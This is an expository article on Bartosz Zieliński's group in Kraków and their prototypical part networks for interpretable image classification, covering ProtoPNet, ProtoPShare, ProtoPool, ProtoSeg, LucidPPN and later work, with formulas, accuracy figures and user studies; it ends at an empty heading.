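# Bartosz Zieliński's research on prototypical part networks

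## How prototypical part networks work and how Zieliński's group took them up

Bartosz Zieliński is a Polish computer scientist, a professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and the director of its centre for artificial intelligence. With Dawid Rymarczyk, Łukasz Struski, Jacek Tabor and others, he develops prototypical part networks, which are image classifiers that explain each prediction with pictures. To label a photograph of a bird, for example, such a network compares patches of it with patches of training photographs, called *prototypical parts*, and the list of matching patches is the explanation. This work builds on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) developed mainly at Duke University and presented in *This Looks Like That*. Since 2020 the Kraków group has been fixing ProtoPNet's weaknesses and extending it to new tasks.

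### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A deep neural network can classify images accurately, but even its designers cannot tell from its millions of parameters why it gave a particular answer. One remedy is a *post hoc explanation*, in which a separate method explains the trained network's output without changing the network. For example, a saliency map colours the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. The alternative is a model that is *interpretable by design*, where the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

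The argument for the second approach is that a separate explanation can differ from the computation it is supposed to describe. Chen and colleagues object that post hoc visualizations do not explain how a network reaches its decisions. The Kraków group gives much the same reason. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) grant that post hoc methods are easy to use because they require no change to the network, but write that they "can produce unfaithful and fragile explanations". In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) criticize them for "biased and unreliable explanations". The two Kraków papers each support this criticism with a single citation and do not test it, so it is better read as a premise of the group's research than as a finding.

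*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Zieliński co-wrote, repeats the premise that post hoc methods only approximate a model, but concedes that prototypical part models have not become a competitive alternative to them. Some members of Zieliński's group have also worked on post hoc methods. In 2026 they presented DAVE, a post hoc method for image networks called vision transformers, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy opracowali metodę, która pozwala lepiej zrozumieć decyzje modeli AI* (2026).

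### From image to class score

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on two datasets that became standard for this kind of network. CUB-200-2011, or CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars covers 196 car models. In both, the classes look alike overall and differ in small parts, which suits a method based on parts. Training needs only the name of the species or car for each image, so nobody has to mark where the wings or headlights are.

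The computation starts with a *backbone*, a network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard classifiers such as VGG-19 and ResNet-34, already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and added two small layers on top. The backbone turns a bird picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, and each of the 49 cells holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called a *latent patch*. Each patch's position in the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the picture.

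A *prototype* is a vector of the same length, and it represents one prototypical part inside the network, for instance the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Every class has ten prototypes of its own. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 latent patches and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, but differs little between a poor match and a very poor one. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, while the score is about 2.4 at d² = 0.1, about 0.7 at d² = 1, and about 0.1 at d² = 10.

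The 49 scores of one prototype form its *similarity map*. ProtoPNet passes only the largest score to the next step, as a measure of how strongly the part is present anywhere in the image. In Chen and colleagues' example, the input image shows a clay-colored sparrow. The head prototype of that species scores 3.954 at its best-matching patch, in the upper right of the picture, while the head prototype of Brewer's sparrow scores at most 1.447. With the ε above, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

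Taking the maximum also discards position, so the contribution of a head and a wing doesn't depend on where they lie relative to each other. Rymarczyk later applied for his own grant, partly to bring the spatial arrangement of prototypes into the explanation, according to the project summary from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), *Improving interpretability properties of prototypical parts-based deep neural networks*.

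The network then computes a score for each class by multiplying every similarity score by the class's weight for that prototype and adding the results. A standard function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a class and its own prototypes and −0.5 between a class and the prototypes of other classes. With only the two head prototypes, these starting weights would give the clay-colored sparrow a score of 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, about 3.23, and Brewer's sparrow a score of 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, about −0.53.

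A user can follow this last part one comparison at a time. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototypical wing. But how the backbone turns pixels into the grid of feature vectors is as opaque as in any other deep network, so "interpretable by design" describes only the steps after the backbone.

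ProtoPNet lost little accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested both with the same six backbones on CUB pictures cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet did better with two backbones (78.0% against 75.1% with VGG-19) and worse with four, losing at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but made the scoring sheet three times as long. On full photographs, single models reached only 72.7% to 75.7%. On Stanford Cars, the gap to the ordinary classifiers was at most 3 percentage points.

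### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages, which may be repeated. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the weights of the final sum stay fixed. The objective adds two distance terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The cluster cost is low when every training image has at least one latent patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low when an image's latent patches are far from the prototypes of all other classes. Together, these terms group the patches that matter for a class around its prototypes and separate the clusters of different classes.

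At this point a prototype is still just a point in the vector space, and there may be no picture that corresponds to it. *Projection* fixes this by replacing each prototype with the nearest latent patch from all training images of the same class. The prototype is then identical to the vector of a patch in a real photograph. To display it, the software enlarges the similarity map to the size of that photograph and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. This removes the need for a decoder. An earlier prototype network used one to draw its prototypes, but it failed to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs.

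Overwriting the prototypes could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction for an image stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the network already classifies the image correctly by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, the top two class scores must be about 14 to 16 points apart, when a perfect match with one prototype is worth about 9, so the theorem covers only the most confident predictions.

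In the final stage, the backbone and prototypes stay fixed and only the weights of the sum change. A penalty pulls the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes from −0.5 towards zero. This is meant to reduce reasoning of the form "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B". Classifying only by features that are present is called *positive reasoning*, and the Kraków group required it of its own models.

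### Where the design causes trouble

ProtoPNet's most visible problem is the number of prototypes. Ten per class make 2,000 for the birds and 1,960 for the cars, and the total grows in proportion to the number of classes. Many of these prototypes are effectively duplicates. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler are both mainly yellow, as Rymarczyk and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper, yet ProtoPNet cannot give them a common prototype for yellow feathers. The separation cost makes this worse, because it penalizes a prototype for resembling a patch of another species even when both birds have the feature. *ProtoPShare*, by the same authors, shows pairs of prototypes that depict the same thing, such as a car's fender, but that training has pushed far apart in the vector space. In his 2023 talk *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*, Zieliński listed the same two limitations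 of ProtoPNet, the large number of prototypes and the distance between similar ones.

It is also hard to know what a prototype means. A latent patch encodes whatever the backbone extracted from its part of the picture: colour, texture, the curve of a beak, perhaps some of the branch behind it. The distance to a prototype reduces all of that to one number, so a user who sees a score of 3.954 for a sparrow's head cannot tell whether the match lies in the stripes, the shape or the shade of brown. Elhadri and colleagues count this among the field's open problems, and note that when several example patches are shown for each prototype, users still have to guess what the patches have in common. They mention a ProtoPNet for house prices whose prototypes are patches of neighbourhood imagery so large that each covers several things. Chen and colleagues had argued that the patches nearest to a prototype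 generally show the same kind of part, but they supported this with example images and chose not to measure it.

The user also sees a rectangle on the new image, the *activation region*. The model positions it by enlarging a 7 by 7 map, as if each cell depended only on its own 32 by 32 pixels. But nearly every one of the backbone's many layers mixes information from neighbouring positions, so a latent patch can reflect pixels far outside its square. When a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the region shown to the user, this is called *spatial misalignment*. It is awkward for a model promoted as faithful. The score does enter the prediction, but the box is an approximation made afterwards, open to the same suspicion that the group directs at post hoc methods.

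### From hand radiographs to prototypes

Zieliński came to the subject through medical imaging. His master's thesis at the Jagiellonian University (2007) and his doctorate at the Polish Academy of Sciences (2012) were both about detecting signs of joint disease in hand radiographs. His Jagiellonian University profile then lists publications on bacterial colonies and microscope images of fungi before his first prototype paper in 2021. He completed his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in 2022 with a dissertation titled *Explainable and interpretable machine learning with biomedical applications*. From June 2023 to June 2026 he led a National Science Centre grant on intuitive explanations. By spring 2026 he was speaking at medical conferences as director of the Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to the centre's *News* page.

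The NCN grant summary, *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, is the fullest statement of Zieliński's aims. It sets out two questions: how to reuse what a model has already learned, to save computing and electricity, and how to present a model's decisions to users such as physicians "so they trust AI results". The plan included numerical measures of interpretability that need no human testers, models whose measure of similarity is closer to people's (two sparrows should count as more alike than a sparrow and an albatross), methods for learning new classes without forgetting old ones, and trials on medical images with doctors.

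On this view, trust has to depend on the reasons for a decision as well as its accuracy. Zieliński told Radio Kraków's *Co „widzi” chatbot?* that chatbots can sometimes make correct decisions for incorrect reasons, and accuracy figures do not show this. The two halves of the aim are in some tension, since a physician can trust an explanation that is wrong. The grant summary allows for this and includes a plan to examine how "comprehensible or confusing" explanations are to the people who use them.

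Zieliński is not the first author of any of the group's main papers on prototypical parts. He is often the last author, the usual position for a senior researcher, and he is not an author of *InfoDisent*, by Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor. The most recent of the main papers is *ProtoQuant*, by Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026).

| Year | Paper | Problem addressed | Zieliński an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
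| 2020 (conference 2021) | ProtoPShare, Rymarczyk and colleagues | Near-duplicate prototypes in different classes | Yes |
| 2021 (conference 2022) | ProtoPool, Rymarczyk and colleagues | Too many prototypes, vague prototypes, training in several steps | Yes |
| 2022 | ProtoMIL, Rymarczyk and colleagues | Microscope slides with one label for the whole slide | Yes |
| 2023 | ProtoSeg, Sacha and colleagues | Explaining a label for every pixel | Yes |
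| 2023 | ICICLE, Rymarczyk and colleagues | Learning new classes without losing old explanations | Yes |
| 2024 | Spatial misalignment benchmark, Sacha and colleagues | Scores that depend on pixels outside the activation region | Yes |
| 2024 | LucidPPN, Pach and colleagues | Prototypes that mix colour with shape and texture | Yes |
| 2024 | InfoDisent, Struski and colleagues | Explaining large pretrained networks without retraining the backbone | No |
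| 2026 | ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | Prototypes that match no training patch or shift under small image changes | Yes |

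## Redundancy: sharing prototypes between classes

Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes duplicate each other. Some duplicates belong to different species. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, for example, each have a prototype for the eye, although they could share one. Other duplicates belong to the same species, which may have several prototypes for the same part of the wing. Duplicates from different species are hard to find by measuring distance in the vector space, because the separation cost has pushed them apart.

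Chen and colleagues' pruning method for ProtoPNet deletes a prototype if its nearest training patches come from several classes, on the assumption that such a prototype shows background. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that about 30% of the deleted prototypes showed meaningful parts of a bird or car. A feature shared by several species attracts patches from all of them, so pruning can delete it. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore merged such prototypes instead of deleting them.

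### Merging after training: ProtoPShare

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and reduces the number of prototypes in steps. Each step ranks all pairs of prototypes by similarity and merges roughly the top 5, 10 or 15%. To merge a pair, the algorithm deletes one prototype, assigns the other to both classes, and adds the deleted prototype's weights to the remaining one's. It then retrains the weights of the final sum for 25 iterations before the next step. Accuracy drops less when each step merges a smaller percentage of pairs.

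The ranking depends on how prototypes respond to images, and their positions in the vector space play no direct part. Let g(x, p) be the similarity score of prototype p on training image x, that is, the highest value in its similarity map. The *data-dependent similarity* of two prototypes p and q is

1 / Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

where the sum runs over all training images. Take a toy case with three images. If p scores 3, 1 and 2 on them and q scores 2.9, 1.1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 0.02 and the similarity is 50. If q scores 1, 3 and 2 instead, they add up to 8 and the similarity is only 0.125. Two prototypes therefore count as alike when the same images activate them to the same degree. The formula ignores where in the image each match occurs, so it could also pair a yellow head with a yellow belly if the two always appear together.

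In one case the algorithm merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. The shared prototypes also roughly show which classes resemble each other. For example, the Audi S5 coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 convertible and none with the Acura RL sedan.

Rymarczyk and colleagues prove a limit on how far merging can change a prediction. The theorem assumes that each class has a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and 0 for the rest. For the correct class, it also assumes that the deleted prototype is within √(1 − δ) of its nearest training patch, and that the distance between the merged prototypes is at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times the distance to that patch, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The limit for the other classes is slightly stricter. Under these conditions, each merged prototype can lower the score of the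 correct class, or raise that of another class, by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), which is between 0.69 and 0.81. The prediction stays the same if the gap between the top two scores is larger than the sum of these changes. If every class has had eight of its ten prototypes merged, as in a cut from 2,000 to 400, the guarantee requires a gap of about 11 to 13 points.

The theorem measures closeness by Euclidean distance, but ProtoPShare's main advantage is that it can merge prototypes that are far apart by that measure. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these merges, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

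With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPShare cut 2,000 bird prototypes to 400 and reached an accuracy of 74.7% on CUB. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start reached 72.6%, and a version in which all classes shared 400 prototypes throughout training reached 68.3%. Training a large set of prototypes and merging them is thus a better way to get a small set than training a small one from the start. But merging still lowered accuracy. In their later comparison, Rymarczyk and colleagues list a ResNet-34 ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes at 79.5%, almost five percentage points above ProtoPShare's result.

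Accuracy is also a weak test of whether the algorithm merges the right pairs. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that merging random pairs worked "surprisingly well" even after removing half the prototypes. Their user study tests the choice of pairs more directly. They showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one chosen by data-dependent similarity and one by closeness in the vector space, and asked which pair had the more consistent meaning. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the data-dependent pair, 61 favoured the other, and 29 were undecided. This is good evidence that data-dependent similarity is better than distance at finding prototypes that look alike. The participants did not have to explain or predict any of the model's decisions, so the study does not show whether merging makes the model easier to understand.

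### Sharing during training: ProtoPool

ProtoPShare must train a full ProtoPNet before shrinking it. ProtoPool, which the group presented at a conference in 2022, learns shared prototypes from the start. It has a pool of 202 prototypes for the birds or 195 for the cars, and each class has ten *slots* to fill from the pool.

A slot is a list of probabilities, one for each prototype in the pool. Its score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by these probabilities. When training starts, every prototype has a probability of about 0.005, so each contributes a little to every slot. By the end, one prototype in each slot should have a probability close to 1. The network can't just pick the most probable prototype for each slot during training, because gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly.

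ProtoPool solves this with *Gumbel-Softmax*, which adds random noise to the values in a slot, divides the results by a temperature τ, and turns them into probabilities with softmax. Without the noise, values of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. ProtoPool lowers τ from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the training data, so a slot can switch between several prototypes early on and then stay with one.

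A class could still fill all ten slots with the same prototype. An *orthogonality loss* discourages this by penalizing the sum of the cosine similarities between every pair of slots in a class. The similarity is 1 if both slots have settled on the same prototype and 0 if they have settled on different ones.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tested the effect of the orthogonality loss and Gumbel-Softmax by removing each one, and then both, from a ProtoPool with a ResNet-50 backbone. Accuracy on CUB fell from 85.5% to 82.4% without the orthogonality loss, to 80.3% with ordinary softmax in place of Gumbel-Softmax, and to 65.1% without either. On Stanford Cars, removing both reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 30.8%.

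The last new component, *focal similarity*, is meant to keep prototypes off the background. ProtoPNet takes the largest value in a similarity map as the prototype's score, so a patch of sky can score highly even if it matches most of the picture. Rymarczyk and colleagues subtract the average of the map:

focal similarity = maximum − mean

For a prototype of a black and white striped wing, subtracting the mean similarity of 0.52 from the maximum of 6.10 gives a score of 5.58. A sky prototype with a maximum of 6 and a mean of 5 would score only 1. Including the mean also lets every latent patch influence training, whereas the maximum alone passes a training signal only through the best-matching patch.

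Focal similarity barely changes accuracy (85.3% without it on CUB), so its value depends on whether people think it improves the prototypes. In the group's study, 40 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how salient the highlighted feature was, from 1 to 5. ProtoPool averaged 3.66, compared with 2.85 for the same model without focal similarity and 2.87 for ProtoTree, a rival model.

ProtoPool's lead over ProtoTree comes mostly from the birds. Averages calculated from the published answer counts are 3.86 for ProtoPool and 2.50 for ProtoTree on CUB, but 3.47 and 3.23 on the cars. The study also comes close to testing what focal similarity optimizes. Focal similarity rewards a prototype for matching a small area, and the workers judged coloured overlays, where a small area stands out but can still leave a viewer unsure what it refers to.

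### Comparison with ProtoTree and TesNet

ProtoTree cut the number of prototypes before ProtoPool did. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged prototypes in a decision tree and used about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. Each branching point compares the image with one prototype, and the strength of the match determines how much weight each branch receives. The leaves hold the class probabilities. Nauta and colleagues argue that breaking the reasoning into small steps makes it easier to follow and makes errors easier to trace.

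The Kraków group objects that a path through the tree may consist mostly of absent features. ProtoTree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species. Rymarczyk and colleagues accept that such *negative reasoning* works when the features and categories are few and fixed, but argue that it becomes slow with many categories and risky with unfamiliar objects. ProtoPool is meant to avoid it by starting each class with a weight of 1 for each of its own slots and 0 for all others.

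Starting from positive weights does not guarantee positive reasoning in the finished model, because the final stage of training can bring negative weights back. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, reimplemented ProtoPool and found 54 negative weights for every 100 positive ones on CUB, compared with 25 for their ProtoPNet. On Stanford Cars the two models were about level, at 11 and 10. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since they warn that their training differed from the original recipes, and their ProtoPool reached only 67.3% accuracy on CUB.

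The strongest rival in accuracy was TesNet, which Wang, Liu and colleagues published in 2021. It keeps ProtoPNet's full number of prototypes but makes those within a class orthogonal, so their vectors point in unrelated directions. All the results below use ResNet-34 and come from the ProtoPool paper.

| Model | Bird prototypes | Accuracy on CUB | Car prototypes | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
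| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |

ProtoPool slightly beats ProtoPNet on the bird dataset with about an eighth of the prototypes, which is an improvement on ProtoPShare. It does not beat TesNet on either dataset. The paper's highest single-model accuracy on birds, 85.5%, comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while the ResNet-34 models were pretrained on the general-purpose ImageNet. The iNaturalist result can be fairly compared with that of ProtoTree, which scored 82.2% with the same backbone, but not with TesNet's.

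With DenseNet-121, however, ProtoPool's accuracy on CUB dropped to 73.6%, below ProtoPShare's 74.7% and ProtoPNet's 79.2%. Enlarging the pool improves accuracy only up to around 200 prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues have no firm explanation for this plateau, but they suspect that the prototypes become entangled and suggest adopting TesNet's orthogonality.

### Whether fewer prototypes are easier to understand

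A pool of 202 prototypes takes less time to inspect than a set of 2,000. The explanation of a single prediction is not necessarily shorter, though, since a ProtoPool class has up to ten slots and a ProtoPNet class has ten prototypes. Sharing also makes each match less informative, because a match with a prototype that belongs to nine species is evidence for all nine rather than for one in particular.

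Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found that this has a large effect. They first measured how often a model makes the same decision on CUB using only its ten highest-scoring prototypes. ProtoPool did so 12% of the time, and only 39% of the time with 100 of its 202 prototypes. They then took images on which ten prototypes were enough, showed people those prototypes with their relative scores and class numbers, and asked which class the model had chosen. People answered correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's decisions and 92.9% of TesNet's, but only 48.8% of ProtoPool's.

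The test suits ProtoPNet better than ProtoPool. Each ProtoPNet prototype came with one class number, so a participant could succeed by counting the numbers without looking at the birds, while each ProtoPool prototype came with three. Unlike the test, ProtoPool's own explanations are organized around the prototypes in the predicted class's slots. All models used the small ResNet-18 backbone, with which ProtoPool reached only 49.5% accuracy on the cars. Even so, the 12% figure does not depend on human judgement, and it means a short list of the strongest matches poorly explains how ProtoPool classifies images.

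Schlinge and colleagues found the same pattern in birds. On an average CUB image, about 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes scored above a tenth of the highest score. ProtoPool also overlapped with the background more than any other model they tested, despite focal similarity. They suggest that this is because many species appear against the same leaves or sky, which makes background easy for classes to share. Sharing worked better on NICO, a dataset with ten easily distinguished kinds of animal, where ProtoPool had about 3 active prototypes per image, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet. The benefit may therefore depend on how different the classes are, and most of the group's evidence comes from classes that look alike.

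It is not clear that more salient prototypes are an advantage either. Davoodi and colleagues also asked people whether a marked region showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject. The approval rate was 95.2% for TesNet, 89.6% for ProtoTree, 65.5% for ProtoPNet and 61.1% for ProtoPool, so ProtoTree scored far higher than the model that had outscored it in the Kraków study. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), by contrast, people had to name which of ten classes a prototype came from, and they were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. The studies used different images, displays and questions. Their conflicting results for ProtoTree suggest that salience ratings do not predict other kinds of understanding.

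### Duplicates within a class

ProtoPool's orthogonality loss makes the slots of a class use different prototypes, but two different prototypes can still show the same wing. The group addressed this kind of duplication in *ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023), a model for *semantic segmentation*, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. ProtoSeg compares each latent patch with ten prototypes per class and gives the patch its own class scores, without taking a maximum over the whole image. It drops ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs and adds a *diversity loss*, which penalizes prototypes of one class for responding to the same places.

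For each prototype, the loss considers only the patches that really belong to its class, such as those on a cat, and turns the prototype's distances to them into a probability distribution. It then compares the distributions U and V of every pair of prototypes in the class, using Jeffrey's divergence:

D(U, V) = ½ KL(U‖V) + ½ KL(V‖U)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The penalty for a pair is exp(−D), and the loss averages it over all pairs. If a cat covers only two patches, and two prototypes have the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) over them, the penalty is about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the second distribution is (0.1, 0.9) instead, the penalty falls to about 0.17.

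Sacha and colleagues measured the overlap between two prototypes by taking the most strongly activated 5% of each similarity map and dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. The diversity loss reduced this overlap from 48.2% to 26.6% on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and from 58.0% to 24.1% on the street scenes of Cityscapes. It also raised the standard segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions in the same way, from 69.6 to 72.1 on Pascal VOC and from 61.6 to 67.2 on Cityscapes. On the test images, ProtoSeg still scored lower than DeepLabv2, the uninterpretable model it builds on, with 72.9 against 79.7 on Pascal VOC and 67.0 against 70.4 on Cityscapes.

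The loss separates prototypes by location, but a prototype at a new location doesn't always have a clear meaning. One cat prototype responds to the nose and another to the rim of the mouth, but a third follows the animal's outline. Calculating the loss also requires labels showing which patches belong to the cat. Segmentation data include these labels, whereas ProtoPNet's training on CUB uses only the species name. Sacha and colleagues left sharing prototypes between classes to future work, so ProtoSeg does not combine sharing with the loss.

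Duplication within classes was still a problem in 2026, when Lin and Wright's *Diverse by Design* showed a ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten prototypes covered nearly identical wing patterns. Lin and Wright scored models on CUB for *coverage* and *diversity*. Coverage is high when prototypes fall on annotated body parts and few parts are left out. Diversity is high when prototypes overlap little and are spread evenly over the parts. ProtoPShare improved coverage from ProtoPNet's 0.443 to 0.594, but diversity only from 0.152 to 0.184, so merging left most of the repetition within classes in place. Lin and Wright did not test ProtoPool. Their statement that no earlier method explicitly addresses redundancy overlooks ProtoPShare's merging and ProtoSeg's diversity loss.

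Their own network gives each species ten prototypes, each with its own attention head, a component that learns its own way of combining information from across the image. When trained with an added penalty for responding to the background, the network reached 81.7% accuracy, a coverage of 0.596 and a diversity of 0.427. The penalty requires an outline of the bird in every training photograph, and the network still has 2,000 prototypes.

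## Ambiguity and evaluation: what a prototype refers to and how that is tested

Users can't be sure which feature (colour, shape or texture) produced a match, because the meaning of prototypes is unclear, or which pixels produced it, because of spatial misalignment. An explanation can identify the feature clearly but get the location wrong, or the reverse, so the two need different tests.

### Early criticism

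In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) studied which features a trained ProtoPNet relies on. They altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of pictures, one at a time. To change shape, they warped the picture along a sine wave. They measured a feature's importance as the drop in the prototype's similarity score at the same patch after the change.

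Some prototypes were misleading. One shows red webbed feet. Its score depended mainly on hue, and its best matches from other species were birds with red feet, although a person might assume that the webbing mattered most. Another shows a red eye, yet birds with black eyes matched it well because they had similar dark and light stripes around the eye. Nauta and colleagues had no correct answers to check their scores against, and their alterations partly overlap, since removing texture can also affect shape.

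A year later, Hoffmann and colleagues questioned the similarity score itself in *This looks like that... does it?* They found that similarity inside the network can differ from similarity in the picture, and showed that image changes such as JPEG compression can disturb ProtoPNet's matches, according to Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

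### Separating colour from shape: LucidPPN

Nauta and colleagues' method can show that hue matters to a prototype, but not which hue activates it. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-branch network in which one branch receives no colour information.

The grayscale branch processes a black-and-white copy of the picture, so it can use only shape, texture and brightness. The colour branch receives the picture shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel on its own, so it cannot detect shapes. For every prototype, each branch produces a similarity map with values from 0 to 1. The network multiplies the two maps cell by cell and takes the largest product as the prototype's score. The score for a class is the average score of its prototypes.

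In one example, the four prototypes of the lazuli bunting score 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72, which gives a class score of 0.86. The 0.81 is 0.9 for shape and texture multiplied by 0.9 for colour. If the colour value were 0.1, the product would be 0.09, and a user could see that the part had the right shape and texture but the wrong colour.

LucidPPN also ties each prototype to a body part, so users can directly compare, say, the heads of two species. This requires part outlines during training, which come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that learns to divide objects into parts from class labels alone.

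The main baseline is PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed to learn prototypes closer to human perception. It shares prototypes between classes, allows no negative weights, and displays each prototype as ten patches. Pach and colleagues also trained a single branch as a control, which receives colour images and the same part outlines as LucidPPN.

| Dataset | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Single colour branch |
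|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 84.3% | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 88.2% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Dogs | 80.8% | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

LucidPPN beats PIP-Net on cars and flowers, but the control beats LucidPPN on all four datasets. LucidPPN's advantage over PIP-Net therefore probably comes from the part outlines. Separating colour lowers accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on birds and 0.3 on cars. Adding LucidPPN's colour branch to its grayscale one raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8% on birds but made no difference on cars, where the same car model comes in many colours.

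Pach and colleagues then changed the hues of the bird pictures at random while preserving their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while LucidPPN's grayscale branch, used alone, stayed at 80.3%. This test measures how much a network relies on hue, not the quality of its explanations, and some reliance on hue is reasonable when classifying birds.

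To test the explanations, Pach and colleagues showed 90 crowdworkers, 30 per model, the prototypes for a model's two most probable classes, without the scores, and asked which class the model had chosen. The workers were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two models is only just significant (p = 0.044).

In the preprint, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) compared only LucidPPN and PIP-Net, with 60 workers, and concluded that LucidPPN's explanations were less ambiguous. The 2025 version includes a control in which workers saw the single colour branch. They scored 69.9%, which is not statistically different from LucidPPN's score, and Pach and colleagues now credit most of the gain to the part outlines. The study also used only pictures that all the models had classified correctly, so workers could succeed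 by choosing the species that looked most like the bird. It therefore cannot show whether the explanations help people notice a model's mistakes.

A smaller study, with 40 workers, tested the colour separation directly. The workers rated how much colour had influenced a decision. Pach and colleagues counted colour as important if LucidPPN was right and its grayscale branch was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. Workers who saw the separate similarity values answered correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for those who saw only the gray and coloured patches. Showing the separate values therefore helped modestly, and people could not judge colour's influence from the patches alone.

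Shape and texture remain mixed in the grayscale branch, and Pach and colleagues leave separating them to future work.

### Letting users split a prototype

A prototype can also be unclear because it responds to two different things, such as heads and wings. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that lets users correct this in a PIP-Net. The user looks at the patches that activate a prototype most strongly and sorts them into concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP then duplicates the prototype along with its class weights and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B. It also trains both copies to ignore patches that belong to other prototypes, and leaves the rest of the backbone fixed. Since prototypes are part of the model's computation, the correction changes the model as well as its explanation.

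An algorithm suggests which prototypes to split, so users don't have to inspect hundreds of them. It groups each prototype's patches by the similarity of their feature vectors and picks the prototypes whose groups differ most.

On CUB, Michalski and colleagues split ten prototypes automatically, using the algorithm's groups instead of a user's. *Purity*, which measures how often a prototype's patches show the same body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for these prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Purity does not measure which visual features the patches share. Ten patches that all show heads may match because of their colour, shape or texture.

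Michalski and colleagues then gave the task to 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants judged 91.7% of the suggested bird prototypes inconsistent, compared with 86.1% for cars and 70.6% for pets. They rated 88.3%, 84.2% and 80.4% of the prototypes, respectively, as more consistent after the split. Sorting the patches of ten prototypes took six to ten minutes on average.

These ratings are encouraging, but the participants were judging changes they had just requested, and no comparison group saw a random split. On the pet dataset, participants agreed on how to label patches only 50% of the time, perhaps because some prototypes contained more than two concepts. The study did not test whether correcting the model helped people predict its decisions.

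### Measuring spatial misalignment

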